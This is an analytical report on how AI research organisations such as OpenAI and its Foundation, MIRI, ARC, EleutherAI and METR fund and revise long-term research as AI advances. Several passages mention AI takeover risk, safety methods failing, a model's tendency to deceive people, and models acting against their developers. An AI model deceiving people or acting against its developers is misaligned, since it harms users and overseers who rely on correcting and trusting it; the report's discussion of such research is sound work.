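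Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's account. He said long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Epoch estimated that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models, which is consistent with Chen's claim. But the other nine-tenths would also include experiments for models due within months, so the estimate doesn't show how much compute went to long-term research.

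Tworek's case shows how hard it is to separate scientific reasons for a research decision from commercial ones. Pachocki may have been right about which research would work, but he was also defending the research that earned OpenAI's revenue while Google was catching up with ChatGPT. A fair test would be how often OpenAI funds promising ideas that compete with its main products, but outsiders would need a list of the proposals it rejected to judge that.

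### What the non-profit does now

The charity that once employed OpenAI's researchers no longer does research. Its spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the for-profit arm took over most of the work. According to ProPublica, the charity still paid several technical staff in 2020, including Tworek, but had no salary costs by 2023. In 2024 it made 22 grants worth $7.6 million, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*. The grants made up about 98 percent of its spending.

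As Bret Taylor testified, the OpenAI Foundation now makes grants and leaves research to the company. The company has the same mission on paper, so moving the research there isn't mission drift by itself, but the researchers now work for an organisation with shareholders.

The Foundation's wealth changed even faster than its work. It grew from about $14 million to $167 billion during 2025, becoming the largest American charity by assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is more than the Gates Foundation or Harvard University has.

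In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, an average of roughly $200,000 each. This was 0.02 percent of its year-end assets. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Foundation had received its new shares just two months earlier and could not spend them like cash.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown since. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Its approvals are ahead of its plan to spend at least $1 billion in a year, though its payments may not be.

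In March 2026 Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, described four areas of work:

- life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease, public health data and neglected causes of death
- jobs and the economy
- "AI resilience", which covers children's use of AI, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models
- support for community organisations

Most of this is ordinary philanthropy, and much of it could do a lot of good. Not For Private Gain accepts that these areas fit OpenAI's mission, but objects to some details. In June 2026, for example, the Foundation became a founding partner of a charity that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid for their partnerships with company money. If OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved shareholders money and left the Foundation less to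 spend on everything else.

### Do the products pay for the mission?

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the Foundation was "now probably the best-resourced non-profit in the world", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Donors had given OpenAI $137 million in cash. The Foundation's stake was worth more than 1,200 times as much at the end of 2025, and that stake exists because OpenAI sold products and took investors' money.

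Products have also paid for research that donations could not have covered. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. This part of the defence is strong if the mission is to build powerful AI and make it available to many people. OpenAI would say that the products themselves benefit humanity, but that argument would justify almost any product with enough satisfied customers.

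The defence is weaker for research that customers will never pay for, and funding such research was the main reason to start a non-profit. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. The Foundation took eight months to approve grants worth about a week of that revenue, and only some of the grants are for AI research.

The Foundation's programme on the safety of AI models is the most likely source of money for such work. Taylor wrote that it would support independent testing, industry standards and "foundational research" that prevents safety problems or detects them early. He didn't give a budget or say how long the grants would last, and a laboratory that wanted ten years of support would need to know both. Manifund expected the Foundation to spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, a quarter of what it expected from Coefficient Giving, whose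 main donors are far less wealthy than the Foundation.

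## Whether long plans survived at smaller laboratories as AI advanced

MIRI, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and EleutherAI never took investors, so no shareholder could push them towards a product, but all three changed their plans as AI advanced. MIRI gave up most of its technical research, and EleutherAI stopped trying to match the largest models. ARC kept its theoretical programme but now hopes to learn within about a year whether that programme is failing. These changes don't look like mission drift, because each laboratory gave reasons that fit its purpose, though those reasons may have been wrong.

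### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI has changed its main work four times since 2000.

| Period | Main work | Why MIRI took it up |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI | Its founders expected such AI to do great good |
| 2005–2013 | Warning about the dangers of such AI | Yudkowsky had come to doubt that it would be safe by default |
| 2013–2017 | Mathematical theory, mostly published | MIRI thought developers would need the theory to build such AI safely |
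| 2017–2020 | A search for new foundations for AI, mostly unpublished | MIRI wanted an alternative to neural networks that people could understand |
| Since 2024 | Public communication and policy | MIRI thought research was going too slowly |

In its mathematical period, MIRI wanted "formal tools for the clean design and analysis" of general-purpose AI, according to its donation profile, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI was small. Soares (2015), then its new executive director, reported that its biggest fundraiser so far had brought in $631,957 from 263 donors. "Logical Induction" (2016), the best-known result of the period, gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It was a real advance in theory, but it didn't provide a way to control a neural network.

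In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private, partly because it feared they could help others build powerful AI sooner. Two years later it reported limited progress. According to Longterm Wiki, it eventually acknowledged that its main research effort had "largely failed".

Outsiders can't check that verdict because they haven't seen the research. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic asked MIRI to disclose at least the cost of its secret projects and the hours spent on them. A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason MIRI didn't publish complete lists of its work and spending.

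MIRI's forecasts led it to change direction again. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, in time. It had also become somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research. It kept some alignment work but moved most of its effort to campaigning and to a team that studies how an international halt might work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

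No donor seems to have forced the change. MIRI raised $1.5 million in 2024 and spent $6.5 million, according to tax figures in Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It covered the $5 million deficit with savings from large gifts in 2020 and 2021, which also let it go six years without a fundraiser.

MIRI asked for money again in December 2025 and raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Before the fundraiser, MIRI (2025) had expected to end the year with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. The $16.3 million in new money would bring its reserves to about $26 million, enough for more than three years at that rate. MIRI could therefore afford long-term research,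 but it no longer thinks there is time for it.

### ARC and the search for explanations

ARC wants to explain a neural network's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested. A computer program would use the explanation, which might be too long and complicated for any person to follow.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. The simplest method is sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting the disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example where this is hopeless. A catastrophe happens only if three unrelated conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance of all three is

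10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

The developer would need about a billion billion runs to see one catastrophe. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and then multiply the estimates.

Multiplying the probabilities is safe only if the conditions are unrelated. If they always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the product. ARC studies this kind of reasoning, which it calls heuristic arguments. The method treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated until an explanation identifies a connection between them.

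In 2025 ARC settled on a more definite target. If a developer estimates a model's average output from *N* random runs, then

expected squared error = variance of the output ÷ *N*

ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation that would let a program, working from the network's structure, do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. For example, simple reasoning might predict that a circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, when the true figure is 49 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC thinks a difference too large to be chance must have a cause in the circuit, which an explanation can include.

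Anyone could meet this standard by writing the answer into the explanation, so ARC requires the explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network.

#### Results so far

ARC's early experiments were discouraging. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes tests on small language models. Methods that used the models' internals did better than simple sampling but worse than more sophisticated methods that used only the models' outputs. ARC then moved to simpler problems, and in 2025 it matched sampling on several of them.

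The main result of 2026 is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. An MLP is a basic type of neural network, and a wide one has many units in each layer. ARC estimated the average output of such networks more accurately than sampling, without running them. But these networks had random parameters, as a network does before training. ARC compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, which covers trained networks, to be much harder.

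Fully explaining large models is still a long way off. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that lack a full explanation, and GPT-3 has over 100 million times as many.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts about obstacles to the programme. One is that nobody may be able to find good explanations, even if they exist. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that people could have raised similar doubts about training, since it wasn't obvious that a network would learn a general rule from separate facts about falling apples and falling pears. The analogy is encouraging, but it doesn't show that finding an explanation takes only about as much compute as training the network, which ARC needs to be true.

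Paul Christiano left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government and returned as executive director in the summer of 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave ARC's research programme about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thought the work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a good chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

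#### METR

ARC's second team, ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, tested GPT-4. It became a separate non-profit called METR in December 2023, the date Marcus gives in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

ARC's separation from its testing team in 2023 probably helped its theorists. Testing has to keep up with every new model, so a laboratory that does both testing and theory will often be tempted to move people from theory to urgent tests.

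### EleutherAI after GPT-3

EleutherAI's volunteers began with a short-term plan to build an open copy of GPT-3, and within two years they had built a model about a ninth of the size. EleutherAI's 2023 retrospective, *The View from 30,000 Feet*, presents the move away from building large models as a return to its members' original goals. Now that open models existed, members could do the research they had wanted the models for "to begin with", on interpretability, alignment and how large models learn.

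For its Pythia project (2023), EleutherAI trained 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters on the same public data in the same order, and saved 154 copies of each during training. Researchers could therefore see when a model acquired an ability and which data it had just been trained on.

The other main change concerned data. In 2020 EleutherAI had released the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text, some of it under copyright. In June 2025 it and its partners released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Biderman argued that copyright lawsuits had made companies more secretive about their training data. A collection that anyone may share lets researchers study the connection between a model and its data without that problem.

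EleutherAI now describes its job as releasing "what the rest of the field needs" to study AI systems. This is a sensible plan for a small non-profit, since a good dataset or a record of a model's training doesn't become useless when a company releases a bigger model. Such releases do become less useful over time, though, because models the size of Pythia can't do many of the things that researchers most want to understand.

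### The argument from short forecasts

MIRI's decision in 2024 rests on a simple argument. Research on controlling powerful AI has to be finished before somebody builds it. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody will, a 20-year programme has a chance of finishing first of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 percent

At 20 percent a year, the chance falls to about 1 percent. A laboratory that believes the 20 percent figure should look for quicker work.

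One answer is that the programme may not need 20 years, because AI could do much of the work. But AI won't speed up every part equally. Suppose it does 70 percent of the work ten times as fast, and doesn't help with the other 30 percent, such as deciding which questions matter. The programme would then take

20 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 10) = 7.4 years

| Chance each year that powerful AI arrives | Chance that a 20-year programme finishes first | The same programme in 7.4 years |
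|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 68% |
| 10% | 12% | 46% |
| 20% | 1% | 19% |

Six of the 7.4 years come from the part that AI can't help with. Making AI a hundred times as fast at the rest would save only about another 15 months.

Companies would use the same AI to build their next models. If that doubled the annual chance of powerful AI from 10 to 20 percent, the programme would have a 19 percent chance of finishing first. This is higher than the original 12 percent but much lower than the 46 percent it would have if AI helped only the safety researchers.

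#### Why start now?

Christiano gives two reasons for a laboratory to do research now rather than wait for AI that may soon do it well. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will stop working before AI is better than people at almost everything. If that happens, he expects people to have months or years to find another approach, and to spend most of that time on emergencies. He also expects AI to remain weak at conceptual research for a while, producing "slop" that looks good but doesn't help.

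He adds that theorists don't need to wait to see what powerful AI looks like. In 2016 he described how it might work, and he thinks the description fits the systems of 2026 well.

Christiano also names one of the main arguments against ARC's work. He thinks it's fairly likely that existing methods could keep AI under control but that developers will apply them badly. If so, a talented researcher might do more good by improving the methods that companies already use than by working on a theory with a 10 percent chance of success. ARC is a good use of that person's time only if the theory is neglected by everyone else, as it certainly is, and would be very valuable if it worked.

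MIRI and ARC both think time is short, but MIRI is trying to get governments to delay advanced AI, while ARC is trying to have work ready that would make use of any extra time. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50% chance of delaying uncontrollable AI by as much as four years. But if MIRI got the very long halt it wants, the slow theoretical research it gave up would be worth doing again.

### How quickly AI is getting better at research

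METR, the team that left ARC, produces the best-known evidence on how much time is left. It gives AI models tasks that skilled people have done or whose difficulty it has estimated, then calculates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025.

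A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 20 years works 40,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 40,000 takes about 10.5 doublings, so models would get there in a little over three years if the trend continued. There are good reasons to doubt this extrapolation, so few people should plan on it.

- **The scale is uneven.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but above that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.
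- **Real work is messier than tests.** Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

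The companies' own reports also show uneven progress. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area.

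The strongest evidence that AI is already shortening research time is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

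Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He thought it was weaker evidence that runaway progress would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

#### Forecasts that moved too fast

A laboratory that plans around such forecasts may have to change its plans often. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, she called her forecast much too conservative.

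But METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but it still shows why a laboratory shouldn't abandon a 20-year programme because of one surprising model. MIRI's change in 2024 doesn't look like that sort of mistake, because MIRI had been losing confidence in its research for more than three years.

### Questions without checkable answers

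In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was written in the proof-checking language Lean and would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (TechSpot, 2026) called it unreadable to humans. A much shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed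 it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI announced in September that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Research that mathematicians expected to take generations can now take much less time.

Both problems had precise statements, and a computer can check a proof of either, so failed attempts do little harm. If an AI model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts give it a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker picks out the correct answer. Without a checker, somebody has to judge ten plausible answers, and choosing the wrong one could mislead the project for years.

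METR found that models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article adds that companies train models mostly on tasks a computer can mark, and that a task such as choosing a research direction is harder to mark this way. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may not last.

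Safety research includes both kinds of question. Anthropic gave AI agents ten known failures to fix, such as a model's tendency to deceive people, and measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour each method closed. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But somebody had to choose the failures and decide how to measure them, so the agents' success is little evidence about dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

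Progress in AI affects which long programmes are still worth having. MIRI's theorists were largely looking for the right definitions, such as what it means for a machine to reason well about itself. A computer can check what follows from a definition but can't yet assess whether the definition was a good choice. ARC took about four years to get from a similarly vague question to the matching sampling principle. It can now measure the error in its estimates, so AI can help reduce it. ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

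The most valuable long-term work may therefore be turning vague questions into ones that a computer can check. But researchers risk choosing a question because it is measurable and missing what they cared about. For example, an estimate could beat sampling on average but fail to account for the rare situation in which a model acts against its developers.

### Signs that a laboratory stopped too early or too late

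A failed programme was not necessarily a mistake, since a good bet with a 10 percent chance of success usually fails. A fair judgement depends on what the laboratory knew when it decided to continue or stop.

MIRI would have stopped too early if other people continued its theoretical work and developers came to use the results, or if powerful AI took another 20 years to arrive. It could test the first possibility now by paying for AI agents to work on its published open problems. If the agents solved several and alignment researchers found no use for the solutions, MIRI probably lost little by stopping. It could also let a few outside mathematicians read its unpublished notes in confidence and report whether that research had reached a dead end.

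ARC's case should be easier to judge because its next step is clear. It needs to beat sampling on trained networks, first tiny ones and then larger ones. Christiano's estimate of 6 to 12 months ends in the summer of 2027. He didn't promise an answer by then, so a delay alone would prove little. But if ARC still had no results on trained networks at that point and continued with the same plan without a new reason to expect success, it would start to look like Cyc. A shift to easier problems would also be a bad sign unless ARC explained how they led back to trained networks.

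EleutherAI left a gap in fully open models when it stopped building large ones, and Ai2 has partly filled it. EleutherAI couldn't have kept up with the cost, so it is hard to argue that the lab stopped too early.

A laboratory that isn't sure whether to end an old programme can keep a small part of it going. Three theorists at $250,000 each would cost MIRI $750,000 a year, or about 9 percent of its projected 2026 budget. They probably wouldn't finish in time if MIRI's forecasts are right, but they would be ready to expand the work if governments agreed to the halt MIRI wants.
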